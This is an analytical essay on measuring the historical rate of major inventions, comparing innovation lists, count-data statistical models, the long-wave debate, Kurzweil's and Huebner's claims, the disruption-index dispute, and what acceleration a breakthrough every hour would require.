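The largest differences between lists come from how important an invention must be to qualify. The strictest lists include only general-purpose technologies, which have many uses across the economy and make other inventions possible. Electricity is a standard example. According to Silverberg, mainstream economists have used the concept to explain much of what his own tradition explains with radical innovations. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, in *Economic Transformations* (2005), identified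 roughly two dozen such technologies in all of history, beginning with the domestication of plants.

The least selective lists are chronologies that try to record everything notable. Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans's *The History of Science and Technology* (2004) has thousands of dated entries, including scientific discoveries as well as inventions. In *Human Accomplishment* (2003), Charles Murray made his threshold explicit by counting how many reference works mention an event, so readers can see how the total changes as the requirement gets stricter.

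The basic innovations and two collections based on patents fall between these extremes. According to Kleinknecht, R. Baker's *New and Improved* (1976) contains about 1,000 "breakthrough" patents, mainly British, for 363 important items from the addressograph to the zip fastener. Van Dulken's *Inventing the 20th century* (2000) selects 100 inventions. The table is ordered roughly from strict to loose and uses Kleinknecht's counts for the three lists of basic innovations.

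| Compiler | What counts as one entry | Period | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar | A general-purpose technology | Since the first farming | About two dozen |
| Mensch, partly revised | A basic innovation | 1800–1968 | 133 |
| Van Duijn | A basic innovation | 1800–1968 | 158 |
| Haustein and Neuwirth | A basic innovation | 1800–1968 | 170 |
| Van Dulken | An invention that shaped the world | 1900–1999 | 100 |
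| Baker | An important item with a breakthrough patent | Before 1976 | 363 |
| Baker | A breakthrough patent | Before 1976 | About 1,000 |
| Bunch and Hellemans | A notable event in science or technology | Since prehistory | Thousands |

The periods differ too much for the totals to be compared directly, but electricity shows how the threshold affects the count. It is one general-purpose technology, but Mensch's list divides it into about twenty basic innovations, including the dynamo, the commutator, the transformer, the light bulb, the electric locomotive and three kinds of electrical welding or smelting. Baker's collection contains about three patents for every item, so counting patents instead of items would nearly triple the total without adding any products.

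"The rate of major inventions" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies a list. AI might not speed up large and small inventions equally, so a single acceleration factor might not fit every list. If AI made minor inventions a hundred times more common but left general-purpose technologies as rare as before, lists with looser criteria would show an enormous acceleration, while the strictest list would show none.

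Some lists can't reveal any change in the rate of invention, because the compiler decided in advance how many entries each period would get. Van Dulken arranged his 100 twentieth-century inventions by decade and gave each of the first nine decades exactly 22 pages, which presumably means ten inventions each. If so, a count from his book would show a constant rate of one invention a year.

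## Estimating a yearly rate from the lists

The simplest way to get a rate from a list is to divide the number of entries by the number of years. In Kleinknecht's counts for 1800 to 1968, the three lists of basic innovations average between 0.8 and 1.0 entries a year. But a single average can't show whether the rate changed during the period, or whether a decade with many innovations was just chance. Statisticians test for both by fitting a model of random events to the yearly counts.

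### The Poisson model

Suppose that every day brings the same small chance of a basic innovation, whatever happened on the days before. If these chances add up to an average of μ innovations a year, the probability that a year will contain exactly j of them is

P(j) = e^(−μ) × μ^j / j!

Here e is the constant 2.718..., and j! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to j, with 0! equal to 1. The only unknown is μ. If μ is one, the formula gives a 37% chance of a year with no innovations, 37% for one, 18% for two and 8% for three or more. Even at this constant rate, an average century would have about 37 years with no innovations and eight with three or more.

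The variance of the yearly counts is their average squared distance from the mean. In a Poisson process it equals the mean. If the chance of an innovation on one day is p, that day adds p to the yearly mean and p(1 − p) to the variance, and these are almost the same when p is tiny. Because the days are independent, their variances add, so the yearly mean and variance are almost the same too. If one innovation made another more likely soon afterwards, the variance would be larger than the mean.

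A century with 100 innovations has a mean of one per year, however they are spread. If exactly one innovation appears every year, the variance of the yearly counts is zero. If twenty years have five innovations each and the rest have none, the variance is four. If the innovations fall at random, the variance will be close to one. Comparing the variance with the mean therefore tests for bunching, and nobody has to decide beforehand when the bunches occurred.

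Kleinknecht's figures for Haustein and Neuwirth's list allow a rough version of this test. From 1901 to 1927 the mean is 0.81 innovations a year and the variance is 0.70, which is about what chance would produce. From 1881 to 1901 the mean is 1.76 and the variance is 2.89. Chance alone would produce such a high ratio of variance to mean in only about one of every thirty 21-year periods, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

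### Adding a trend

A rate that changes over time also raises the variance, so the test can mislead when it covers two centuries. The usual remedy is to let the rate grow or shrink steadily:

μ(t) = exp(a + bt)

exp(x) means e raised to the power x, and t is the number of the year. The constant a sets the starting level and b sets the growth. In this form, the rate cannot be negative, and it changes by the same factor, e^b, every year.

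De Groot and Franses fitted a model of this kind, with cycles added, to the 213 yearly counts, from 1764 to 1976, in Silverberg and Verspagen's merged series. They estimated a at −1.222 and b at 0.0105. Leaving out the cycles and counting 1764 as year 1, the fitted rates are:

- In 1764, exp(−1.222 + 0.0105) = 0.30 a year, or one basic innovation every three years or so.
- In 1976, exp(−1.222 + 0.0105 × 213) = 2.76 a year.

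The rate grows by a little over 1% a year and doubles every 66 years (ln 2 / 0.0105). Over the whole period, the curve implies about 236 innovations, an average of 1.1 a year. If all 213 yearly counts were draws from one constant rate, their expected variance would also be 1.1. The trend alone would raise it to about 1.6, so anyone who ignored the trend could easily mistake growth for bunching.

The table compares the fitted trend with the averages that Kleinknecht calculated from Haustein and Neuwirth's list alone.

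| Period | Haustein and Neuwirth's list, innovations a year | Fitted trend for the merged series, innovations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1861–1881 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 1881–1901 | 1.76 | 1.13 |
| 1901–1927 | 0.81 | 1.44 |
| 1927–1962 | 1.44 | 1.99 |
| 1962–1972 | 1.27 | 2.51 |

The merged series should have higher rates, because it includes innovations that only van Duijn listed. The two columns never differ by more than a factor of two, which gives some confidence in the general size of the rate. They differ much more in how the rate grows. The fitted trend nearly triples between the first period and the last, while the rate from the single list peaks before 1901.

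Other estimates of the growth are lower. In *Long waves and 'evolutionary chaos' in a simple Schumpeterian model*, Silverberg and Lehnert (1993) tested several innovation series and found a highly significant exponential trend in the rate. Silverberg reports that the rate grew by 0.5% to 1% a year, depending on the series. At 1%, it doubles in 69 years, which is close to de Groot and Franses's result. At 0.5%, it doubles in 139 years and would only have tripled between 1764 and 1976, instead of growing ninefold.

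Extended to 2026, the curve gives 4.7 basic innovations a year, but the series has no data after 1976. If growth had slowed to half a per cent a year then, the figure would be 3.5, and if growth had stopped, it would be 2.8. A steady exponential may not be the best description even of the years the series covers. Silverberg and Verspagen got a significantly better fit by adding a term in t², which lets the growth rate change over time.

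The curve also does badly for early dates. It implies a rate of one basic innovation every 53 years in 1500, and only about three in the sixteenth century. A compiler who searched that century carefully would probably find more.

Some newer series run past 1976, but they count different things. Taalbi, in *Innovation waves and technological transitions. Sweden, 1909-2016*, counted innovations in Swedish engineering and found a long-run rise in the number per head. Products also became more complex over the period, so one entry from 2010 may represent more inventive work than one from 1910. A count of one country's engineering products doesn't measure how many basic innovations the world now produces.

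### More bunching than chance

After Silverberg and Lehnert removed the trend, the variance was much closer to the mean but still significantly above it. Statisticians call this excess overdispersion, which is common in real counts. Rodríguez's *Models for Count Data with Overdispersion* illustrates it with the number of papers published by biochemists with doctorates.

*Negative binomial regression* describes two ways overdispersion can arise. The true rate may vary for reasons that the model leaves out, or one event may make further events more likely. The rate of listed inventions might vary from year to year because of wars, easy credit, or a compiler who searched some periods harder than others. One invention could also lead to others, since a new component such as the transistor makes many other products possible. A high variance alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

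The negative binomial model allows for overdispersion by letting each year's true rate vary at random around the trend. The mean is still μ, but the variance becomes

variance = μ + αμ²

where α measures the extra variation. If α is zero, the model reduces to the Poisson. Take a mean of two innovations a year and, purely for illustration, an α of 0.5, which makes the variance four. Under the Poisson model 14% of years would be empty and fewer than 2% would have six or more innovations. Under the negative binomial, 25% would be empty and 6% would have six or more. The average rate is the same, but both lean years and bumper years are more common.

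Silverberg and Verspagen found that this model fitted their merged series significantly better than a Poisson model, even one with a more complicated trend, so the bunching was real. They found no regular period in the bunching and no persistence, in which a burst of innovations leads to more innovations afterwards. They concluded that writers who attribute long economic waves to clusters of basic innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

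The lack of persistence is evidence against a simple chain reaction in which each innovation soon sets off the next, but it doesn't rule out looser connections between inventions. Silverberg and Verspagen's *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology* models technology as a space that inventors explore. Silverberg reports that innovations cluster in this model without any economic wave to cause them. The clustering is stronger for more radical innovations. If real inventions behave this way, the rate for the most important ones will be the hardest to estimate, because they are the rarest and the most clustered.

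Mensch's economic explanation, that firms take up radical inventions only in bad times, is known as the "depression-trigger" hypothesis. He supported it by showing that inventions are spread more randomly over time than innovations, as one would expect if firms left inventions unused until a depression. Clark, Freeman and Soete replied that innovations appear throughout the long wave, but mostly early in the recovery.

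The merged series supports Mensch for only part of the period. De Groot and Franses found that innovation peaked in 1883–1886 and 1934–1936, shortly before the economic low points of 1893 and 1940, as Mensch would have predicted. But innovation reached a low in 1851–1853, soon after the economic low of 1848. They called this reversal surprising and said there were too few waves to tell which pattern would prevail.

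### The dispute over cycles

Silverberg and Verspagen found no regular period in their series, but de Groot and Franses reported five in the same data, with lengths of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. To represent a cycle of C years, they added two terms to the exponent of the trend formula:

β₁ sin(2πt/C) + β₂ cos(2πt/C)

The sine and cosine rise and fall once every C years. Together, the coefficients β₁ and β₂ determine how large the cycle is and when it peaks.

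To choose the cycle lengths, De Groot and Franses ran 66 regressions, one for each length from 1 to 66 years. Each regression included the trend and one cycle. They then put the five cycles that fit best into one model. The p-value for each cycle is the probability of getting a fit at least that good if the cycle did not exist. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Cycle length | p-value |
|---|---|
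| 5 years | 0.0082 |
| 13 years | 0.112 |
| 24 years | 0.0046 |
| 34 years | 0.341 |
| 61 years | 0.0001 |

The 13-year and 34-year cycles fail the usual test of statistical significance. Without a real 34-year cycle, chance alone would produce a fit this good about one time in three. De Groot and Franses kept both cycles because changing any one length, with the others fixed, did not improve the fit. That supports 34 years over 33 or 35, but it is not evidence that a cycle of about that length exists. The 2009 journal version of their paper has the same five cycle lengths.

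The other three p-values look much better than they are, because the researchers had searched for the lengths that fitted best. A search through enough lengths will find some that fit random data well. Multiplying each p-value by 66, the number of lengths tried, is a crude but cautious correction. The 61-year cycle then has a p-value of 0.007 and remains significant, but the p-values for the 24-year and 5-year cycles rise to 0.30 and 0.54. This correction is probably too strict, since cycles of 60 and 61 years are almost the same curve and hardly count as separate attempts. Still, two of the original researchers later acknowledged the general problem in *Testing for harmonic regressors* (Franses, de Groot and Legerstee, 2007), which describes testing a cycle as "not standard" when its length also has to be estimated, and calculates special critical values for such tests.

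The Poisson model also assumes that the variance equals the mean. When the variance is larger, which is called overdispersion, the model's standard errors are too small and its p-values are misleading, as LibreTexts' *Overdispersion* explains. If the true variance were 1.5 times the mean, for example, the standard errors should be 22% larger. Silverberg and Verspagen had already found overdispersion in this series, so even the p-value for the 61-year cycle is probably too low.

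The series also contains only three peaks of that cycle, in 1819, 1880 and 1941. In *When is a Wave a Wave?*, Silverberg (2005) warned that short records can seem to show long cycles where none exist. In many economic series, slower fluctuations are larger, but no particular length stands out. In a limited stretch of such a series, the strongest apparent cycle will be about half as long as the record. Silverberg thinks this is why economists with 100 to 150 years of data kept finding waves of 50 to 60 years. The innovation series is longer, at 213 years, but de Groot and Franses tried no cycle above 66 years, and their strongest result was close to that limit.

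The cycles also add little to the fit. The full model had a pseudo-R² of 0.184, where zero means that a model explains nothing. The test regressions, which included the trend and a single cycle, had values of roughly 0.115 to 0.15, so most of the fit probably came from the trend.

De Groot and Franses saw support for their cycles in the similar ones that economists had reported in prices, output and investment. But the economic cycles they list include lengths of 2, 3, 4, 7 to 11, 13, 14, 15 to 25, 32, 40 and 48 to 60 years, so almost any five numbers would come close to something on the list. They also pointed out that their lengths are close to the Fibonacci numbers, which include 5, 13, 21, 34 and 55, but they wanted more evidence before drawing a conclusion from this. In a later review of many studies, *Common socio-economic cycle periods* (2012), they reported a set of cycle lengths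 common to most social and economic variables. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the variables were independent, because prices, employment and output all affect one another.

Kleinknecht made a more modest case for waves. He took periods of strong and weak economic growth, moved them twelve years earlier, and tested whether the average number of innovations differed between them. He found poor evidence of waves before the mid-nineteenth century but two clear waves afterwards. The swings were also significant in Haustein and Neuwirth's list alone, so the result did not depend on his counting innovations more than once if they appeared in several lists. Haustein and Neuwirth's list has 37 innovations for the 21 years from 1881 to 1901 and 22 for the 27 years from 1901 to 1927. If the rate had been constant, an imbalance this large would occur by chance about one time in 300.

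Silverberg objected to Kleinknecht's method. Kleinknecht used a t-test, which assumes that data follow a bell curve, and small yearly counts do not. He also divided the series into periods chosen with long waves in mind. Any random series has stretches above and below its average, so a researcher who can adjust the boundaries may just be picking out those stretches. This is less of a concern for Kleinknecht, because he took his dates from economic data and got similar results with leads of 10 and 15 years. In *Who was right?*, Kleinknecht and van der Panne (2006) still defended the idea that innovations cluster.

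Kleinknecht accepted that no statistical test could prove that the waves recur regularly, because there had been so few, while Silverberg and Verspagen accepted that innovations cluster more than chance would predict. Their results are compatible if the rate of innovation rose and fell after 1850, but too irregularly for the pattern to help forecast it. A baseline taken from two or three decades could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two.

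### How precise the rate is

Random variation adds little error to the average rate over the whole series. In a Poisson process, the standard deviation of a count is the square root of its expected value, or about 15 for 236 innovations, so chance alone would typically move the average by only 6 or 7%. Overdispersion would increase this somewhat, but the choice of list matters more. For the twentieth century, Haustein and Neuwirth's list gives about one basic innovation a year, while the trend fitted to the merged series rises from about 1.2 a year to 2.8 by 1976.

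A looser or stricter definition of a major invention would change the rate much more, so one to three a year is an order-of-magnitude estimate only for basic innovations as these compilers defined them. It can't be used to predict how often laboratories will produce results that newspapers call breakthroughs.

Random variation matters much more over a single decade. At 2.8 basic innovations a year, the expected number is 28, but chance alone would often produce anything from 18 to 38. If the true rate rose by a quarter, the expected number would be 35, and nobody could confidently distinguish the rise from chance. A doubling would raise the expected number to 56, which would be hard to miss once historians had decided which innovations were basic.

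## Whether major inventions are coming faster or slower

The trend fitted to basic innovations doubles every 66 years, but the best-known claims about technological progress are much more extreme. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil holds that the pace of technical change doubles roughly every ten years, while the physicist Jonathan Huebner holds that innovation peaked in the nineteenth century. Both worked from lists of important events, and much of their disagreement comes from how they analyzed those lists.

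### Milestones since the origin of life

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each stage of evolution supplies the tools for the next, so the stages keep getting shorter. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined the law as "the inherent acceleration of the rate of evolution" and treated technology as a continuation of biology. His most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate doubles every decade, and each decade counts at the rate reached by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is about 14,800.

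For the period before computers, Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of milestones such as the origin of life, agriculture and the telephone. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, with gaps of billions of years between the earliest milestones and a decade or two between the most recent. When critics said that he had chosen events to fit the line, Kurzweil added more than a dozen lists by other people, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The points were somewhat more spread out but still followed the line.

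A line like this can appear even if the true rate of events has been constant. Suppose one event has happened every year for ten billion years, all of them equally important, and a compiler includes an event from T years ago with probability 1/T. The list will contain about 2.3 events from between 10 and 100 years ago, another 2.3 from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, for a total of about 21. The typical gap between events on the list grows in proportion to their age, which produces a straight line on logarithmic axes.

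Real compilers plausibly behave a little like this, because they know less about the distant past and divide recent technology more finely, as Haustein and Neuwirth did with computing. The chart's geometry also helps produce the line, because the gap after a milestone can never exceed the time since that milestone, so no point can lie above the diagonal, whatever happened in history.

Kurzweil used other people's lists, so he can't be accused of picking his own favourites, but the lists still have this bias because their compilers all looked back from roughly the same date. Someone compiling a list in 1500 might well have drawn a line that pointed to 1500. A reader commenting on the chart in Kevin Kelly's newsletter accepted that the rate is not special at any point on it, but objected that the Singularity was never really about a rate. That may be a fair account of Vinge's idea, but it means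 the chart can't be used as evidence for the Singularity.

In September 2005 a blogger at Washington Monthly complained that if the line on the chart continued, the Singularity should be imminent, not forty years away. Kurzweil replied by email that extending a log-log plot isn't valid, and that exponential growth has to show up on a linear time axis. He was right about the plot, because each step along its time axis divides the time remaining before the present by ten, so the axis never reaches the present. For the same reason, the chart can't be used to predict when anything will happen.

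The physicist Theodore Modis analysed the milestones more formally in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He combined more than a dozen lists into 28 "canonical" milestones by grouping events whose dates clustered together. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the jump in complexity multiplied by the time until the next milestone, so halving that time doubles the jump. An exponential curve and an S-shaped curve both fitted the results. Modis preferred the S-shaped curve, which put the fastest change at about the present and slower change ahead, whereas Kurzweil expected runaway change from similar data.

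Modis calculated complexity from the gaps between milestones instead of measuring it separately, so any bias towards recent events carries over into his curve and would produce a peak close to the compiler's own lifetime. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* converted the milestones into a rate per year and found that the rate is almost perfectly inversely proportional to the time remaining until around 2029, when it would become infinite. The imaginary compiler's list has nearly the same shape, except that its rate becomes infinite at the date of compilation, so a close fit can't distinguish real acceleration from a bias towards recent events.

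Kurzweil's other evidence includes decades of steady exponential improvement in memory chips and processors. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he doesn't mention the many technologies that have violated his law. In any case, improvement in one product, such as a chip that gets cheaper every year, is different from new kinds of product appearing more often.

### Innovations per billion people

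Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from Bunch and Hellemans's chronology and divided each year's count by the world's population. Grouped by decade, events per person peaked around 1845, then fell through most of the twentieth century despite better education and the invention of the computer.

Huebner expected the rate to follow a bell curve if technology has a limit, rising as inventions build on one another and falling as the limit approaches. He adjusted the bell to become taller and narrower as population grows, and fitted it to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003:

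r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²)

Here r is the number of innovations a year per billion people, P is the population in billions and t is the year. The curve peaks in 1873. Multiplying r by P gives the total number of innovations a year, which Huebner did not tabulate.

| Year | Population, billions | Innovations a year per billion people | Innovations a year, total |
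|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.4 | 16 | 23 |
| 1950 | 2.5 | 13 | 33 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6 | 36 |
| 2024 (forecast) | 8.0 | 3 | 23 |

Even on Huebner's curve, the total kept rising for a century after the rate per person had peaked. To estimate how close the world was to its limit, he added up all past and future totals. He calculated that by 2004 people had reached 85% of what is economically possible, and that they would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

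Those percentages depend on choosing a bell curve, which always falls to zero and so always implies a limit. Huebner argued that without a nearby limit, innovations per person should grow exponentially, because inventors have more to build on. But if the world produced 40 innovations every year forever, the number per person would fall whenever the population grew, even though technology would never stop advancing. A falling rate per person is evidence against Kurzweil's kind of acceleration, but it is weak evidence that invention is nearly finished.

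Huebner argued that dividing by population was a cautious choice. World output per person grew 9.6-fold in the twentieth century while population grew 3.8-fold, so dividing by output per person would have produced a steeper decline. He also thought the list overstated innovation in recent years, since it includes 37 separate events from space shuttle missions.

Dividing by population is still awkward, because most people never have the chance to invent anything. Suppose a rich region produces 40 innovations a year per billion people and a poor region produces none. The rich region grows from half a billion people to one billion, and the poor region from one billion to five. The world's annual number of innovations doubles and the rich region is as inventive per person as before, but the number of innovations per billion people worldwide halves. *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005)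 makes the related argument that innovators are becoming a smaller share of the world's population.

Huebner had seen this problem and checked his result against the number of patents granted to American residents, divided by the American population. This rate peaked in 1916 and then fell, with an upswing in the 1990s. The futurist John Smart replied, as Reason (2005) reported, that the latest data put the rate back at 95% of its peak. A bell curve shouldn't recover like that, although patent numbers also respond to changes in the law. Smart added that lists of inventions miss much progress because it happens inside familiar products. For example, a Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars, but their technology is very different.

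Other lists partly support Huebner. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, a 2012 comparison by Michael Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's numbers and those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. But Huebner and Murray both relied on reference works, which may have the same gaps. *Inventive processes in nature* presents a later series, measured per billion people. Its first seven points come from a timeline of inventions, and its last two come from patent applications, assuming that 2% of them are put to real use. Assuming 4% would have doubled the last two points, so the series is a poor guide to recent change.

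The merged series of basic innovations supports a milder conclusion than Huebner's. Its fitted rate and the world's population both roughly tripled between 1873 and 1976, so the rate per person hardly changed.

### Finding breakthroughs in the text of patents

Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy avoided expert lists altogether in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021). They looked for patents that differed from earlier ones but resembled later ones, using the text of about nine million American patents from 1840 onwards. Their method has four steps:

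1. Represent each patent by its terms, giving more weight to terms that were rare in earlier patents.
2. Measure how closely it resembles the patents of the previous five years.
3. Measure how closely it resembles the patents of the following years.
4. Divide the second similarity by the first.

A patent that scores 0.3 for similarity to later patents and 0.1 for similarity to earlier ones has an importance of 3. After adjusting for differences between years, the economists called the top 10% of patents breakthroughs and counted them per person in the United States. Breakthroughs were common in the 1880s (mainly in electricity and transport), the 1920s and 1930s (mainly chemicals and electricity), and after 1980 (mainly computing and communications).

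This looks much more like a series of waves than like Huebner's long decline. The index doesn't depend on which inventions historians remember, but its count of breakthroughs partly reflects how many patents the patent office grants. Because the index adjusts for differences between years, it also can't show whether the average patent has become more or less important.

The patent office's technology codes suggest an earlier slowdown. Design World's *Are engineers really becoming less innovative?* reports that about 150,000 codes had accumulated by the late 1800s and that few have appeared since, because most patents combine existing technologies. But classifiers have little reason to create a code for a new device if they can describe it by combining old ones.

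### The disruption index

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, used citations instead. They reasoned that when a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later researchers will cite it without citing the papers it built on. For any paper, they looked at the next five years and counted F, the later papers that cite it but none of its references; B, those that cite both; and R, those that cite only its references. The index is

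CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

and it runs from −1 to 1. A paper with F = 6, B = 2 and R = 12 scores 0.2. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, while a 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham on calculating the structure of electrons scores −0.22, because later physicists went on citing the theorems behind it. Both papers led to Nobel prizes, so a low score doesn't mean that a discovery was minor.

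Park and colleagues calculated the index for 25 million papers published from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents granted from 1976 to 2010. The average for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Between 1980 and 2010, the average for patents fell from 0.30 to 0.06 in computing and communications and from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while researchers published more and more work that was not disruptive.

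### Missing references

If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and the formula becomes F / F. A single citation then gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Suppose every paper's true score is zero, but the database has lost the references of 10% of old papers and 1% of new ones. The average measured score will fall from 0.10 to 0.01, a 90% decline, even though the true scores haven't changed.

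Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that the measured decline in disruptiveness came largely from errors in the data. A bug in plotting software had left 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents, all with a score of exactly 1, off the original charts, although the averages included them. When these were removed, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. Holst and colleagues also checked 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have some.

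*Nature* published the critique, together with a reply, on 12 August 2026, after almost three years. By then the critique's title contained only the weaker claim that such errors "can partially drive" the decline, but Vincent Ginis, who led the work, still maintained in VUB's *More nuanced view decline in scientific innovation* that almost all of the reported decline disappears. He added that this doesn't prove science is becoming more groundbreaking.

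Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics had used a worse database of papers. A fifth of the items they could match to another database were not research, and the critics' sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides. The database used for the 2023 study contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had checked, and it had recorded the references of 45 of those correctly. Park and colleagues also defended including papers that really have no references, such as Dennis Gabor's on holography, because such papers sometimes open a new field.

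They then reran their own data with the critics' adjustment for works without references. The index still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, roughly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. For patents, it fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010. Both declines were highly statistically significant, but the decline for papers is roughly a fifth of the unadjusted decline in the fields above, and the decline for patents is about half. The model also allows for other changes in citation habits, so the difference can't all be attributed to missing references. Most of the fall in the original charts for papers is therefore doubtful, but a smaller decline probably remains.

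The dispute continued after the exchange in *Nature*. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) pointed out that outsiders can't easily settle it because the 2023 study used a commercial database that its authors were not allowed to share. In October, Curry saw signs of a possible compromise (*Meta Morsels 3*, 2026).

### Other tests of the index

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argued that growth in publishing lowers the index by itself. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely later papers are to cite something on it, which increases B and R. They analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found no meaningful trend in the index after controlling for such changes. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, they think disruptiveness may even have risen between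 2005 and 2015. But their data begin after the steepest part of the reported decline.

On the other side, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 105 studies, most of which found a decline in disruptiveness. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote it, and many of the studies use the same few databases, so they aren't 105 independent confirmations. The most useful studies don't rely on citations to measure disruption. One used the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Others reported rising disruption in fetal surgery and, after 2014, in AI research.

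One of the largest studies in the inventory covers 41 million papers. It found that the share with a disruption score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed stable. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) found that the number of highly disruptive patents had increased since 1980, especially in information technology.

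It is also unclear how well the index identifies breakthroughs. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, note that a paper can score 0.33 based on three later papers. Using data from another study, they found that Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of disruptive papers, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. They suspect that the index partly reflects local citation habits in small or underfunded research systems. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, plan to ask immunologists to name revolutionary discoveries in their field and then check whether the papers reporting them score highly. They published the plan in October 2026, before collecting any answers.

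### What scientists think of Nobel-winning discoveries

For their 2018 article *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen showed scientists at leading universities pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and asked which was more important. In physics, 93 people made 1,370 comparisons. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often a discovery from each decade beat discoveries from other decades.

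The physicists favoured the 1910s to the 1930s, when their predecessors developed quantum mechanics, and generally rated later work lower. In both chemistry and medicine, respondents rated discoveries from the second half of the century slightly higher than those from the first. Collison and Nielsen concluded that the most important breakthroughs were arriving at a nearly constant rate, although spending on science had grown enormously.

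The survey can compare the importance of prizewinning discoveries, but it can't measure how many important discoveries were made. The Nobel committees award roughly the same number of prizes each year, so if important discoveries became ten times as common, most would go without a prize. The comparison also ends with the 1980s, because too few discoveries from after 1990 had won prizes yet. The consequences of older discoveries have had longer to appear, which may partly explain why physicists preferred them.

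### Total count, count per person and importance

The number of inventions, the number per person and their average importance can move in different directions. On Huebner's curve, the total rose from 23 to 36 a year between 1873 and 2000, while the number per billion people fell from 16 to 6. The combined importance of a year's innovations still increased if the average innovation in 2000 was more than about two thirds as important as one in 1873.

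The baseline rate is a total, so a fall in inventions per person doesn't reduce it. Both Huebner's curve and the series of basic innovations show the total rising for most of the twentieth century, though neither supports a doubling every ten years. Inventions per person are more useful for guessing what additional minds would achieve, but it is better to divide by the number of researchers than by the whole population. Ritter (2026) notes in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that economic growth per researcher has fallen since the 1950s and 1960s.

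Averages of importance are the easiest of these figures to misread. Suppose machines added nine papers for every one that people wrote, and none of the machine-written papers was highly disruptive. The total number of papers and the number per person would both rise tenfold, and the share that were highly disruptive would fall by 90%, but the number of highly disruptive papers would stay the same.

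## What a breakthrough every hour would require

Anyone who claims that breakthroughs will arrive every hour is making a claim about a rate, and a baseline shows how large an acceleration factor it needs. An average year has 8,766 hours, so:

interval in hours = 8,766 / (baseline rate × acceleration factor)

The fitted trend reaches 2.8 basic innovations a year in 1976, or one about every 3,130 hours (130 days). Accelerating that rate by a factor of 10 would cut the interval to 13 days, a factor of 130 to one day, and a factor of about 3,100 to one hour. At one an hour, the roughly 236 innovations that the trend implies for 1764 to 1976 would take less than ten days.

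### How much depends on the word "major"

Other definitions of a breakthrough give very different rates. Counting general-purpose technologies gives two dozen in roughly ten thousand years, or 0.0024 a year. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) suggests that for most of history a landmark conjecture in mathematics was settled "perhaps once a decade". Under a looser definition, Huebner's curve gives 36 innovations for the year 2000. Bryan Kelly and colleagues classed a tenth of some nine million American patents as breakthroughs, which comes to roughly 5,000 a year since 1840.

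| What counts as major | Baseline rate, per year | Interval with a factor of 10 | Factor needed for one a day | Factor needed for one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose technology | 0.0024 | 42 years | 150,000 | 3.7 million |
| Proof of a landmark conjecture | 0.1 | 1 year | 3,700 | 88,000 |
| A basic innovation | 2.8 | 13 days | 130 | 3,100 |
| A notable event on Huebner's curve | 36 | 1 day | 10 | 240 |
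| A breakthrough patent | 5,000 | 11 minutes | already exceeded | 1.8 |

A breakthrough every hour would require an acceleration factor more than a thousand times larger if "breakthrough" means a general-purpose technology than if it means a basic innovation. By the patent measure, breakthroughs have been less than two hours apart on average since 1840. The patent office grants far more patents now than it did in 1840, so breakthroughs by this measure almost certainly happen more than once an hour today, without an intelligence explosion.

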